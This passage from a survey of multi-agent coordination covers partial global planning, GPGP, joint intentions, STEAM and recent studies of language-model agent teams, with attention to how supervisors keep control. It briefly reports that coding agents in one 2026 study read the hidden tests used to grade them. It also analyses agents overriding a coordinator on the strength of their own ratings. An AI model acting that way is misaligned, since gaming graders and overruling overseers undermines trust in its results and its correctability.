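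Lesser suggested that for the exchange to work, agents' local results must be valid more often than not, or agents must be able to solve enough parts of the problem correctly using local data alone. Agents must also be able to detect errors before they spread widely, and must not depend too much on the order in which information arrives. He offered these conditions as intuitions and called for a theory to quantify them.

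Errors that all the agents share are harder to catch, because agents find mistakes by noticing that their results conflict. If every station has the same wrong description of a vehicle's sound, their maps may fit together and still all be wrong. The three agents in distributed Hearsay-II were copies of one program, so a word missing from its vocabulary would have been missing from all three. Agents that all use the same language model may have a similar weakness. Carver and Lesser's theorem does not rule out such errors, because it compares the network with a centralised system that uses the same methods. They note that even the most probable explanation of all the data can be incorrect if the system has a poor model of its domain. To find such an error, a supervisor needs evidence from outside the team, such as a person's sighting of the vehicle.

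Exchanging results also does little to stop agents from duplicating work in progress. By the time A sends B a finished track for their shared strip, B may have done most of the same work. To avoid this, B would have to know what A intended to do next, which A's results don't include.

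## Agents share their plans and their commitments

If A tells B that it will process their shared strip next, B can start somewhere else. Knowing another agent's plan also helps an agent decide what order to work in. In Lesser's example of two agents with rated tasks, agent 1 could have sent its useful result in time if it had known what agent 2 was about to do.

Agents can't reliably learn each other's plans and commitments by watching one another. In *Commitments and conventions*, Jennings describes a robot that sees another robot heading for exit 2, assumes it will leave that way, and heads for exit 1. But the other robot is only going to pick something up near exit 2 and also plans to leave by exit 1, so they get in each other's way. An outside observer has the same difficulty. In an example Jennings takes from the philosopher John Searle, people in a park run to the same tree when it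 suddenly pours. Dancers whose choreography ends at that tree would make the same movements, but only the dancers are coordinating.

### Partial global planning

In the later 1980s, Edmund Durfee and Victor Lesser developed partial global planning, a method for sharing plans, on the vehicle-monitoring testbed. Each agent plans its own work and sends a summary of its plan to others. It uses the summaries it receives to build a partial global plan, which shows how several agents' local plans fit together. The plan is partial because it covers only the agents and goals that the agent has heard about.

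A local plan records the agent's goals and the major steps it will take towards them, in order. The agent estimates when each step will start and finish and how confident it will be in the result. It lists individual operations only for the next step, because those for later steps depend on results it doesn't have yet. For example, B might plan to process the middle of the road until time 20 and then the strip it shares with A until time 30. It would also list the order in which it will test the next few candidate tracks.

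B sends the other agents a summary that leaves out only the short-term detail. As Jennings explains, an agent that needs a result from B usually doesn't depend on how B produces it, and B can still change its methods if it hasn't announced them. The summary is also closer to what a supervisor approved than a list of operations would be.

When A receives B's summary, it looks for goals that could be parts of a larger goal. Two tracks may belong to one vehicle if a vehicle of that type could have travelled from the end of one to the start of the other in the time between them. If so, A forms a joint goal of building a single track and sets out both agents' steps side by side. If A links the tracks by mistake, it can end up coordinating with B over a vehicle that B has never detected.

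The agent then tries to improve the order of the steps by hill-climbing, a search that makes one small improvement at a time. It rates each step in the current order. A step gets a higher rating if its result will help another agent, or if it can use a result that another agent will have sent by then. It gets a lower rating if it would only repeat another agent's work. The agent tries swapping steps and keeps any new order with a higher total rating, stopping when no swap raises the total.

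Suppose B plans to process the middle of the road first and the shared strip second. The middle rates 30, because B has no help against its ghost tracks, and the strip rates only 10, because A will already have processed it, for a total of 40. If B does the strip first, it rates 25, because A can skip it and finish its own track sooner. The middle then rates 60, because A's track will have arrived. The total is now 85, so B swaps the steps. Ten steps can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and hill-climbing examines only a few of them. It may miss the best order, but that matters little when the estimates will soon change.

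The agents also plan how to combine their results. In Durfee's account, an agent repeatedly looks for the two partial results that some agent could combine earliest, then treats the combination as a new partial result. For example, the agent might find that B can join A's track to B's own at time 32 and that C can add the eastern part at time 40. A supervisor could then see in advance which agent should have the finished map, and when.

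A partial global plan can also show that one agent has too much work and another has none. An agent that notices B's backlog and D's idle processor can propose a plan in which D takes over some of B's readings. D can accept the plan or send back a changed version, such as one in which D starts later. In the contract net, a manager finds out who is available by asking for bids. Partial global planning can skip this step, but the proposing agent's information about D may be out of date.

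Jennings points out that agents using this method might never agree on a joint plan, because their plans keep changing and each change takes time to reach the others. A and B can therefore hold different partial global plans at the same time. A supervisor who reads only A's copy learns what A believes about B, which may not match what B now plans to do.

### Who may change whose plan

Durfee and Lesser added a separate organisation for coordination to the testbed's roles. It determined which agents sent plans to whom, which could build plans for others, and how much authority each sender had. They could have one agent coordinate the others, or have all of them coordinate as equals, without changing which sensor data each agent processed.

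Authority in this scheme is a matter of degree. An agent adopts a plan it receives if

rating of the received plan × sender's authority weight > rating of the agent's own plan.

Suppose a coordinator sends B a plan rated 60, and B gives the coordinator's plans a weight of 1.5, so the plan counts as 90. B adopts it if B's own plan is rated 80, but keeps its own plan if that is rated 100. In the second case, B would adopt the coordinator's plan only if the weight were above about 1.67.

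This rule offers some protection against outdated orders. Suppose the coordinator tells B to keep searching the middle of the road, but B has just received strong signals showing that the vehicle has turned off the road. B can rate a plan to follow the vehicle at 100 and act on it without waiting for permission. If the weight were so large that the coordinator's orders always prevailed, B would have to keep searching a road the vehicle had left.

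But B would do the same if the strong signals were ghosts. The coordinator's plan might be right because it takes account of A's and C's tracks, which B hasn't seen, and B would still overrule it because B rates its own plan at 100. Since the comparison uses an agent's rating of its own plan, an overconfident agent is the hardest to correct. Agents that rate all their plans generously will weaken the coordinator's authority even if nobody changes the weights.

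A supervisor can adjust the weights, but no single weight will protect against both outdated orders and overconfident agents. It helps to vary the rule by the kind of instruction. B's rating of its own plan might reasonably decide which part of the road it searches first, but an order to stop or a limit on what B may do should apply regardless of that rating. The supervisor could also require B to report each refusal with both ratings and the evidence behind its own, since the rule alone doesn't show why B refused.

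### Commitments based on task dependencies

The original method was specific to vehicle tracking, and its agents exchanged complete schedules at one fixed level of detail. *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms* (Decker and Lesser, 1995) presented a general version, Generalized Partial Global Planning (GPGP). Each GPGP agent has its own scheduler, which tries to honour the commitments that separate coordination mechanisms make to other agents.

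The agents describe their work in a notation called TÆMS, short for Task Analysis, Environment Modeling, and Simulation. It represents a group of related tasks as a tree with a deadline. The lowest level of the tree lists the actions an agent can schedule, each with an expected duration and quality. Some tasks are only as good as their worst subtask, so agents have to do all the subtasks well. Others are as good as their best subtask, so doing one well is enough. Links record dependencies between tasks. One task "enables" another if it has to come first, and "facilitates" another if doing it first makes the other faster or better.

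An agent uses one of the five original mechanisms to tell other agents about tasks that affect their work, and another to send results. If several agents could do the same task, a third mechanism leaves only one of them committed to it. The remaining two commit an agent to finishing tasks that enable or facilitate another agent's work by a deadline. A designer can switch off any of the five. If a supervisor wants two stations to check each other's readings, for example, the third mechanism should be off because it would remove the duplicate work.

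In an example from Decker and Lesser, agent Y can help agent X by finishing a task early. Y first checks with its own scheduler that it can finish by time 7 with a quality of at least 45. It then promises X the result by time 8, because a message takes one unit of time to arrive. Y doesn't tell X which method it will use. In another of their examples, one agent's result halves the time another agent needs for a task and raises the quality by half.

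Agents in GPGP can break their commitments. When an agent's most valuable schedule would break a commitment, the agent compares what it would gain with what it would lose by breaking it. Commitments to do enabling tasks are harder to renegotiate than commitments to do merely helpful ones. An agent that changes a commitment tells the agents it made the commitment to. Decker and Lesser also describe how an agent receiving a commitment could tell the sender that it is worth more than the sender assumed. This would have helped in Lesser's example, where agent 1's ratings left out the benefit to agent 2.

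A supervisor can check a promise with a deadline and a minimum quality more easily than a general statement of intent. But the mechanisms respond only to dependencies that the agents have detected, so no agent will make a commitment about two tasks if nobody has recorded that they affect each other. Lesser, Decker and colleagues (2004) explain in *Evolution of the GPGP/TÆMS Domain-Independent Coordination Framework* that GPGP deals mainly with scheduling, and much less with setting goals or breaking them into tasks. In one application, simulated aircraft service teams used it to avoid conflicts such as refuelling an aircraft while another team was rearming it, but somebody still had to specify that those jobs conflict.

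GPGP agents try to maximise the total value of what the team achieves, and Lesser and colleagues don't assume that the team must achieve every goal. A team could therefore drop a low-value goal that its supervisor considered essential. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to give the goal a higher value or make it a fixed requirement. Like other researchers in this tradition, Decker and Lesser assume that agents are truthful, but a truthful agent can still pass on information that it wrongly believes.

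### Joint intentions and the duty to tell

Other researchers began by asking what team members owe one another. Signs and rules coordinate drivers in ordinary traffic, but Cohen and Levesque (1991) do not count this as teamwork. In *Teamwork*, they contrast it with a convoy, in which drivers decide to travel somewhere together.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes a convoy in which one driver leads another until the second knows the way home. Suppose each driver intends to do their part, and both know this. If the leader realises that she doesn't know where the follower lives, she has to give up her intention, and nothing in the agreement stops her from driving off without telling the follower. Even considerate drivers can misunderstand each other. If the follower pulls over because of engine trouble, the leader may think he now knows the way and carry on. Knowing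 this, the follower may be afraid to pull over.

To prevent such failures, Levesque and colleagues define a joint commitment, which they call a joint persistent goal. A team has a joint persistent goal to achieve *p* if:

- its members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true;
- they mutually believe that each of them wants *p* to become true;
- until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it can never become true, or that their reason for wanting it no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has *p* as a "weak goal".

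Mutual belief means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. A member has a weak goal if it still wants *p*, or if it has privately discovered that *p* is already true or impossible and wants the whole team to know this. Later versions of this definition add the case in which *p* is no longer relevant. A joint intention is a joint commitment to carry out an action together, with the members mutually believing throughout that they are doing so.

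A member who learns that the goal is finished can therefore stop pursuing it but must try to tell the others. Members who only suspect that someone else has given up are still committed. In the convoy, the follower has to signal when he knows the way, and the leader must tell him if she can no longer lead. If he pulls over without signalling, she should assume that he still needs her.

Levesque and colleagues compare the duty to inform teammates to a contract, under which a person must be ready to show that they have done the work. A supervisor can use this duty by requiring agents to inform the supervisor too. The supervisor would then know when agents think a goal is finished, but not how they are pursuing it. Two agents could remain committed to the same goal while using methods that undo each other's work.

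### When an agent may drop a commitment

The definition of a joint persistent goal contains both a commitment and the conditions for ending it, but Jennings separates the two. A commitment is a pledge to do something. A convention is a rule for when an agent should reconsider the pledge and what it should do then, including whom it has to tell. Designers can change a convention to suit the circumstances without changing what a commitment is.

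Jennings argues that all coordination mechanisms reduce to commitments and conventions. In partial global planning, for example, an agent that sends out its plan commits itself to the work listed there, and by implicit convention it reports only significant changes. The claim is so broad that a counterexample would be hard to recognise, but the distinction helps a supervisor ask of any team what each agent has committed to doing and when it may stop.

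One of Jennings's sample conventions is for a network with little communication capacity. An agent that completes its task tells every agent whose work is related to it. If it gives up because the task is impossible or no longer needed, it must tell every agent that depends strongly on the result. If the network isn't overloaded, it also tells agents that would have benefited from the result but could work without it. Suppose B has promised D some readings to process, which D needs before it can start, and has promised C a track that would speed up its work. If B has to abandon both tasks, it must tell D. When the network is overloaded, B can leave C uninformed, and C may waste time waiting for the track.

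Joint commitments require more communication than this. At a minimum, a member must tell all the others if its commitment to the shared goal changes, or if it keeps the goal but no longer intends to pursue it with this team. When a member drops out, the others must decide whether they can still succeed.

Jennings's own model, joint responsibility, also commits agents to a shared plan. Jennings reports that it produced a high degree of coordination in software for managing an electricity network, even when conditions were unpredictable. If an agreed plan won't work, or if the agents can't carry it out or have carried it out badly, they drop it but keep the goal. They first try to plan again with the same members. If they can't, they look for a plan that a different team could carry out, and they abandon the goal only if they find none. Each of these steps takes the agents further from the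 plan their supervisor approved. A supervisor might let them adjust the plan among themselves but require approval before they replace a member or give up the goal.

Conventions also determine how often agents reconsider their commitments. An agent that constantly reconsiders has little time for its work, while one that never reconsiders may continue after the work has become useless. Jennings describes experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff in which "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their plans, did better than more cautious ones. But he adds that more sophisticated conventions become much more valuable when conditions change quickly.

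### A helicopter team that loses its scout

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe applied joint intentions to simulated helicopter pilots in military training exercises. His group had first written separate coordination rules for each situation they expected. These rules worked for two or three pilots, but larger exercises in 1995 and 1996 produced failures nobody had foreseen. After one engagement ended abnormally, the commander flew home and left the rest of the company behind. In another exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it.

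Tambe built STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork, rather than keep adding rules for each new failure. Each agent has its own copy of the team's plan, which shows which activities are joint and who takes part in them. To start a joint activity, the leader broadcasts a request and waits for every member to confirm. If a reply doesn't arrive in time, the leader repeats the request. A member that discovers that an activity is complete, impossible or irrelevant must make sure the team knows this before ending it. For example, a pilot that sees tanks on the route tells the others to end the planned flight, rather than evading the tanks alone. It also gives the tanks' position and direction so that the others can evade them too.

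The crashed scout example shows how STEAM monitors a team. The company waits at a holding point while a scout examines the position ahead. Tambe specifies this joint activity as an AND combination, so it fails if either the scout or the waiting group can't do its part. An attack is an OR combination and can continue while at least one pilot can still fight.

When the scout crashes, the other pilots detect the loss and infer that the activity can't succeed as planned. They then start a joint repair by looking for another pilot or subteam that can scout, excluding any that already has an indispensable role. A suitable replacement announces that it is taking over and gives up any old duties that conflict with the new role. If no one suitable is available, the pilots agree that the mission has failed and return to base.

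STEAM gives a supervisor a clear record of such a change, because the replacement has to announce its new role, but STEAM doesn't require the supervisor's approval. A subordinate follows the leader's choice of activity even if it would have preferred another. It can still report that the chosen activity is impossible, a claim the supervisor can check. Under the authority weights in partial global planning, by contrast, an agent can refuse a plan simply because it rates its own more highly.

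Tambe reports that STEAM dealt with all the failures on a sample list from the earlier exercises and avoided almost all such failures in benchmark runs. For example, if a company's orders assigned no scout, one of its subteams could take over the role. If a scout crashed and no replacement was available, the company at least went home instead of waiting forever. These results show that STEAM can handle problems its designer knew about, but they don't show how often it fails on new ones.

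The general rules could also be reused. All 283 rules in the helicopter attack teams worked without additions in a second type of mission, in which helicopters escorted troop transports. A simulated football team, whose players had trouble recognising what their teammates were doing, used only 110. STEAM teams took part in about ten large military exercises, and the human pilots who had set their missions evaluated the teams favourably.

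### The cost of keeping everyone informed

One objection to commitment theories is that a team could spend all its time announcing what it is doing. Cohen and Levesque accept that joint activity has an overhead, but argue that it makes a team robust against certain failures and misunderstandings. The theory requires mutual belief, which agents can sometimes reach without sending a message, as when two pilots flying side by side in clear weather can both see that they have reached a landmark.

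STEAM uses this to decide when a message is worth sending. Let τ be the probability that the others don't already know a fact, *M* the cost to the team if they act without knowing it, and *C* the cost of telling them. Staying silent has an expected cost of τ × *M*, so an agent sends the message only if

τ × *M* > *C*.

Suppose sending a message carries a penalty of 5, and the confusion when others miss a landmark carries a penalty of 20. If there is a 10% chance that they haven't noticed the landmark, the expected penalty for silence is 2, so the agent says nothing. In fog, the chance might rise to 50% and the expected penalty to 10, so the agent reports the landmark. If missing a tank carries a penalty of 200, the agent reports it even if there is only a 10% chance that the others have missed it. These numbers are invented; STEAM used only low, medium and high values. If an agent isn't sure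 that an event will end the activity, it also considers the penalty for a false alarm and may send a milder warning.

Tambe compared this rule with two alternatives in teams of four pilots under six sets of conditions. "Cautious" pilots always communicated, while "reckless" ones did so only when silence could be very harmful. The team that used STEAM's full rule completed its mission under all six sets of conditions, and sent more messages when visibility was poor. The cautious team also succeeded, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed, and under normal conditions it got stuck before it reached its battle position.

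The cautious team sent so many messages that it could no longer run in real time with more than six agents in the attack mission, or seven in the transport mission. All the agents shared a single workstation, so a faster machine would have raised these limits. The reckless team managed one version of the transport mission with only one or two messages, but performed badly when the transports arrived late. A test in which everything goes to plan can therefore make communication seem less necessary than it is.

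Agents can also send fewer messages by telling only those whose work a change affects. In STEAM, a subteam that ends its activity doesn't have to tell the whole company. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus, whose theory of shared plans also influenced STEAM, hold that team members need to know that a colleague has a way to do its part, but don't need to know what it is.

None of these measures guarantees mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues assume that a team can always reach it, but Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved that this is impossible when messages may get lost. An agent that sends a message doesn't know it arrived until it gets a reply. The other agent then doesn't know whether its reply arrived, and every further reply has the same problem. In practice, agents have to accept something weaker, such as a confirmation from each member. Levesque and colleagues also mention that a commitment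 can have an expiry date. This helps a supervisor because an agent that has failed can't announce that it is giving up.

Agents using STEAM's rule weigh only the disadvantages to the team when deciding whether to communicate. Pilots don't report a landmark that they can all see, but a supervisor elsewhere may have no other way of knowing that they have reached it. The team using the rule also communicated little while its joint work was going smoothly, so silence could mean either that all was well or that an agent had stopped working. To keep a supervisor informed, a designer would have to estimate separately what the supervisor doesn't know and what harm that could cause. The agents would then send some reports that none of their teammates need.

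## How much agents should tell one another, and through whom

Tambe's rule determines whether a single message is worth sending. Before work starts, a designer also has to decide how much agents will tell one another and whether their messages will pass through a coordinator. Agents can fit their plans together better when they share more. But an agent needs time to read a plan and adjust to it, and by then the sender may have changed the plan.

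### Counting the messages

Suppose a team has *n* agents, and each changes its plan once per round. Under lateral organisation, every agent tells every other, so each sends *n* − 1 messages and the team sends

*n*(*n* − 1).

Under central organisation, one of the agents is the coordinator. The other *n* − 1 agents each send it a plan, and it sends each of them a reply, which makes

2(*n* − 1).

With 10 agents, that is 90 messages a round against 18. With 100 agents, it is 9,900 against 198.

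However, a coordinator doesn't reduce the load on the busiest agent. In a lateral team of 100, each agent sends 99 messages and receives 99. If one of the 100 acts as coordinator, it still sends and receives 99, while the other agents each send one and receive one.

Adding a layer of coordinators reduces the load at the top. Suppose the 100 agents form ten groups of ten, each coordinated by one of its members, and one of the ten coordinators also coordinates the other nine. The team still sends 198 messages, because every agent except the one at the top sends one message up and receives one back. But the agent at the top handles only 36 of them. The drawback is that information travels more slowly. A change of plan in one group may take four messages in succession to reach an agent in another group, compared with two through a single coordinator and one if the agents communicate directly.

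The formulas also assume that all agents report at once. If only one agent changes its plan, it can tell the others directly in *n* − 1 messages. Using a coordinator takes one message to the coordinator and up to *n* − 1 from it, which doesn't reduce traffic. A coordinator reduces traffic only when it can handle several changes together or knows which agents a change doesn't affect.

### Two networks of sensing stations

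In their 1991 paper *Partial Global Planning*, Durfee and Lesser measured the overhead of these arrangements on the vehicle-monitoring testbed. Using four stations, they compared lateral and central organisation with a ring, in which each station passes plans to the next, and with an arrangement in which stations exchanged no plans. Solution time is in the testbed's simulated time units.

| Four stations | Solution time | Messages |
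|---|---|---|
| No exchange of plans | 81 | 17 |
| Ring | 62 | 31 |
| Central | 48 | 52 |
| Lateral | 46 | 59 |

Stations that exchanged no plans still sent one another tentative results, which account for the 17 messages in the first row. Sharing plans laterally cut the solution time by 43% but more than tripled the number of messages. The returns diminished quickly, with the ring adding 14 messages and saving 19 units of time. Going from ring to central added 21 messages and saved 14 units, and going from central to lateral added 7 messages and saved only 2 units.

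Lateral organisation was fastest here because a station could act on a neighbour's plan as soon as it arrived, without waiting for a coordinator to receive it, work out a joint plan and send that back. In the ring, news might have to pass through two other stations before reaching the last one.

Durfee and Lesser also tried a hierarchy in a network of ten stations. Runtime is how long the whole simulation took, so it reflects all the stations' computing, including their planning.

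| Ten stations | Messages | Runtime (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange of plans | 216 | 583 |
| Lateral | 415 | 429 |
| Central | 363 | 208 |
| Hierarchical | 403 | 161 |

The network that sent the fewest messages needed the most computing, because stations that don't know one another's plans do a lot of unnecessary work. Lateral exchange removed some of that work but added other work, because each of the ten stations built its own partial global plan and the network did much the same planning ten times, whereas a central coordinator did it once. In the hierarchy, each coordinator planned for fewer stations, which made its search smaller and cut the runtime by a further 23%, even though the number of messages rose by 11%.

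Central organisation was also faster than lateral organisation at reaching a solution in the larger network. With ten stations, some plan is nearly always changing while others are still being sent, so stations working as equals often act on different information about the team's plans. Two of them may then repeat the same work, or each may leave a task to the other. Stations that take their plan from one coordinator may get it late, but they all get the same plan. With only four stations, such disagreements were rare enough that waiting for the coordinator lost more time, and lateral organisation was faster.

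The measured difference in messages is much smaller than the formulas predict. For ten stations, they predict that lateral organisation needs five times as many plan messages as central organisation, but the measured totals were 415 messages for lateral and 363 for central. This is partly because the totals include tentative results. But even if 216 messages in each total were results, lateral organisation would have sent only 1.35 times as many plan messages as central (199 against 147). For the ratio to reach five, the stations would have had to send 350 result messages under each organisation, far more than they sent without any plans to guide them.

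Timing probably explains the rest. Under partial global planning, stations report significant changes as they happen rather than all at once, so the coordinator often has to answer one change at a time and saves few messages. In these experiments, central organisation therefore helped mainly with computing and consistency, and a designer who chose it only to reduce traffic would have gained little.

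### Messages that agents can leave out

A task may also require much less communication than its description suggests. Lesser and Corkill describe a 2002 study in which Xuan and Lesser began by working out the best joint policy, a rule for what the agents should do in every combination of situations, for an idealised problem where each agent always knows the other's situation. Agents without that knowledge would have to report their situations to each other at every step to follow such a policy exactly.

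Xuan and Lesser found that, at least in examples with two agents, the policy was still optimal without many of these reports. They then let each agent assume that the other was in whatever situation was likely under its policy. This removed a lot of communication and made the result only slightly worse.

In the four-station example, if B knows that A normally finishes their shared strip by time 20, A doesn't need to report its progress at times 5, 10 and 15. It needs to report only if it will be late and the news would change what B does. Agents can send even fewer messages if they have some freedom to reorder their work, because they may find an order in which they rarely need updates from each other.

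A colleague, Mostafa, reached a similar result by studying a class of problems whose structure made reporting look useful. She found it very hard to construct a case in which the best strategy required it. Lesser and Corkill conclude that agents are often more loosely connected than a list of all their dependencies would imply. They also observe that simple coordination works well when agents have very little to do or far too much, or when their behaviour varies too widely to plan around. Elaborate coordination is worthwhile when the load is moderate and agents are fairly predictable.

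These savings depend on predicting what a teammate will do. Xuan and Lesser's agents followed explicit policies that a researcher could analyse in advance. A language-model agent has no such written policy, so a designer who removes its progress reports relies on a guess about how it usually behaves.

### How language-model teams communicate

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) tested the message arithmetic on teams of coding agents. In its 1,902 runs, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small Python programs, and most teams were free to decide whom to contact. In one task, each agent held a different part of a specification, and the team had to combine the parts. Teams of two sent an average of 6.1 messages, teams of four sent 28.5, and teams of eight sent 71.3. In another task, where agents wrote successive steps of a processing chain, the number of messages grew as team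 size to the power of 1.92, close to the square that the lateral formula implies.

Much of this growth came from introductions. Pairs of agents usually made contact early in a run, and most pairs communicated little afterwards. In the task with the divided specification, agents sent each teammate an average of about three messages in teams of two and 1.27 in teams of eight.

Destefanis and Aste also used a sixteen-step chain, which gave every member of a larger team work to do. Teams of eight and sixteen both averaged about 47 messages, because the larger teams had mostly switched from writing to individuals to broadcasting to everyone. Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding agents no longer increased the number of messages.

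That is true of messages sent, but a broadcast in a team of sixteen has fifteen recipients. If each recipient is counted separately, the teams of eight delivered about 120 messages per run and the teams of sixteen about 520. If the agents read everything they received, doubling the team more than quadrupled the reading. Whatever the agents read also has to fit in their context windows.

A shared file can avoid some of this overhead. An agent writes an entry once and others read it when they need it, as with Hearsay-II's blackboard. When the researchers required teams of eight to coordinate through files, the text they generated fell by about 42% on the task with the divided specification. On the four-step chain it rose by 10%, because agents there were already passing their work along in files. With sixteen agents on the longer chain, the same rule increased token use from 333,000 to 578,000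 per run without improving success.

Naming one agent the coordinator in its prompt had no visible effect on who communicated with whom, and no reliable effect on success. This doesn't contradict the 1991 results, because Durfee and Lesser's coordinator received the other stations' plans and had the authority to change them, while these agents were only called coordinators.

The message counts are better evidence than the success rates, because agents in the main experiment could access the hidden tests used to grade their programs, and teams often read them. The researchers therefore repeated the most important comparisons in 244 runs where agents could not access the tests. The findings about shared files and coordinators were still supported.

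### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Anthropic's comparison of a team of research agents with a single agent could not separate the benefit of organisation from that of using more tokens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) came closer by giving single agents and teams the same total number of reasoning steps, so a single agent could take more steps than any one member of a team. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, task set and structure.

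The researchers tested a single agent and four kinds of team. Members of an independent team never communicated, and an aggregator only joined their outputs. A centralised team had an orchestrator, and members of a decentralised team debated in rounds. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct communication between members. The table gives the single agent's score on four task sets and how much better or worse three of the teams did, as a percentage.

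| Task set | Single agent's score | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The financial questions had parts that agents could research at the same time, such as regulatory filings and news of a merger. The crafting tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do, and the other two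 used up part of the budget.

On real software faults, all four kinds of team did 2% to 15% worse than the single agent. On command-line tasks, the independent team did 2% better than the single agent and the centralised team 19% worse. The researchers used only 20 tasks from each set, so small differences mean little.

Central organisation did not reduce overhead, which compared with a single agent was 285% for centralised teams, 263% for decentralised teams and 515% for hybrid teams. In both centralised and decentralised teams, the number of calls to the language model grows with the number of agents multiplied by the number of rounds, so an orchestrator that goes through many rounds with its workers can require as many calls as a debate.

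An orchestrator did provide a check on errors. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised teams by only 4.4. These figures estimate how much extra computing coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. The ranking still supports having somebody examine results before the team combines them.

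Across all the task sets, teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Above that level, a team has fewer failures to correct but still has the full overhead of coordination. The researchers' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back to test it, so it is more useful for choosing a structure than for predicting how much a team will gain. The tests used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models will pass 45% on more tasks, but the threshold may be different for them.

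### When one agent holds all the information

A single agent has no teammates with whom it must share what it knows. The strongest evidence for using a single agent comes from experiments in which researchers gave the same information either to one agent or to a team.

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing problems equally among the agents in teams of 2 to 100. Some problems, such as finding the largest of many numbers, required only that one agent collect a partial answer from each of the others. Some, such as computing a running total, required agents to exchange information mainly with their neighbours. Others, such as sorting a list spread over the whole team, could require information from any agent to reach any other. The table shows how far the teams' success rates fell below a single agent's, as a share of the single agent's rate, when they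 used the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Agents | Collecting partial answers | Exchanging with neighbours | Exchanging with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 5 | 30% | 33% | 70% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 20 | 24% | 62% | 84% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |

On the hardest problems, a single agent with all the data succeeded 80% of the time, and a team of two succeeded 41% of the time. Each additional agent brought its own share of data, so the single agent also struggled as the total grew. With fifty shares of data, the single agent succeeded on the hardest problems 26.7% of the time, while teams of fifty never did.

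Every agent had to submit the complete answer, and the success rate was the proportion of agents that got it right. This scoring may be stricter than a supervisor needs, because one correct answer is enough if it is clear which agent has it. Often that was unclear. In one run, a hundred agents calculated a checksum and submitted twelve different answers, although 86 of them agreed on one.

In many failed runs, agents had exchanged too little information. One agent submitted an answer after hearing from only 28 of the 100 agents and was wrong by a wide margin. In teams of 100, agents running DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest model in the study, sent an average of about 1,400 messages, or 0.14 in each direction between any two agents. It would take 9,900 for every agent to message every other once. More exchange would not have prevented every failure, because some agents collected all the data and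 then miscalculated. Teams often chose a sensible route for their messages without instruction, such as sending their numbers to one agent to find the maximum. On the hardest problems, however, Liu and colleagues found that an agent in this role could not cope with everything it received.

The same loss occurs with documents. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built problems from legal, financial, medical and software material and identified the smallest set of facts needed to solve each one. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were divided among a team than when a single agent had them all. It fell another 19.9 points when team members had to find the facts in longer documents. The comparison somewhat favours the single agent, because the researchers kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when given all the facts.

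A single agent can also resolve conflicts between parts of a task that separate agents may never settle. Destefanis and Aste had teams write an eight-step program for calculating invoices. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight failed in all ten. Each time, the mistake concerned whether to round at every step or only at the end. One agent was instructed to pass the tax on unrounded, and another to round everything at the end. These teams discussed rounding in every run but never agreed. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps.

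A group of people may also do better sharing one agent than having one each. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups of users who had to share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four of their environments, groups did worse with a separate agent for each user than with one agent for everybody. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped with the shared budget. For the food order, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages worked better.

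A single agent is also easier to supervise, because there is only one local plan to read and one program to stop. A team is justified only if it can do something that one agent can't do, or can't do in time.

### What a team can add

The experiments with divided information give the single agent all the facts without making it collect them. In a sensor network, bringing the data together took the most resources. Today the data may be too large for one context window, or its owners may not allow it to be combined. A single agent that had to collect the data itself would lose some of the advantage it has in these tests.

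Dividing work can also save time. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents planned routes for robots in a building with two floors and nine robots on each. Six agents, three to a floor, finished their search in a median of 595 seconds, while a single agent that saw both floors but changed one route at a time took 1,200 seconds. The team could search both floors at once because routes on one did not affect routes on the other. Routes on the same floor could still conflict. In one set of runs on a single map, all nine robots arrived, but between one and five collisions remained, all between robots that belonged to different agents.

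A team can also explore more than one idea, but too much exchange may prevent this. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose a field called agent management science that would borrow from research on human organisations. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that worked in phases solved 78%. Because agents that work together tend to settle on the same line of reasoning too early, the phased system explored alternatives and had a team check each promising answer.

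This resembles the distraction that Lesser saw in distributed Hearsay-II. The phased system differed from the team of four in several ways, so the extra 21 points don't measure the effect of communication alone. Still, the result shows that a team can benefit from deciding when its members should share ideas, as well as how.

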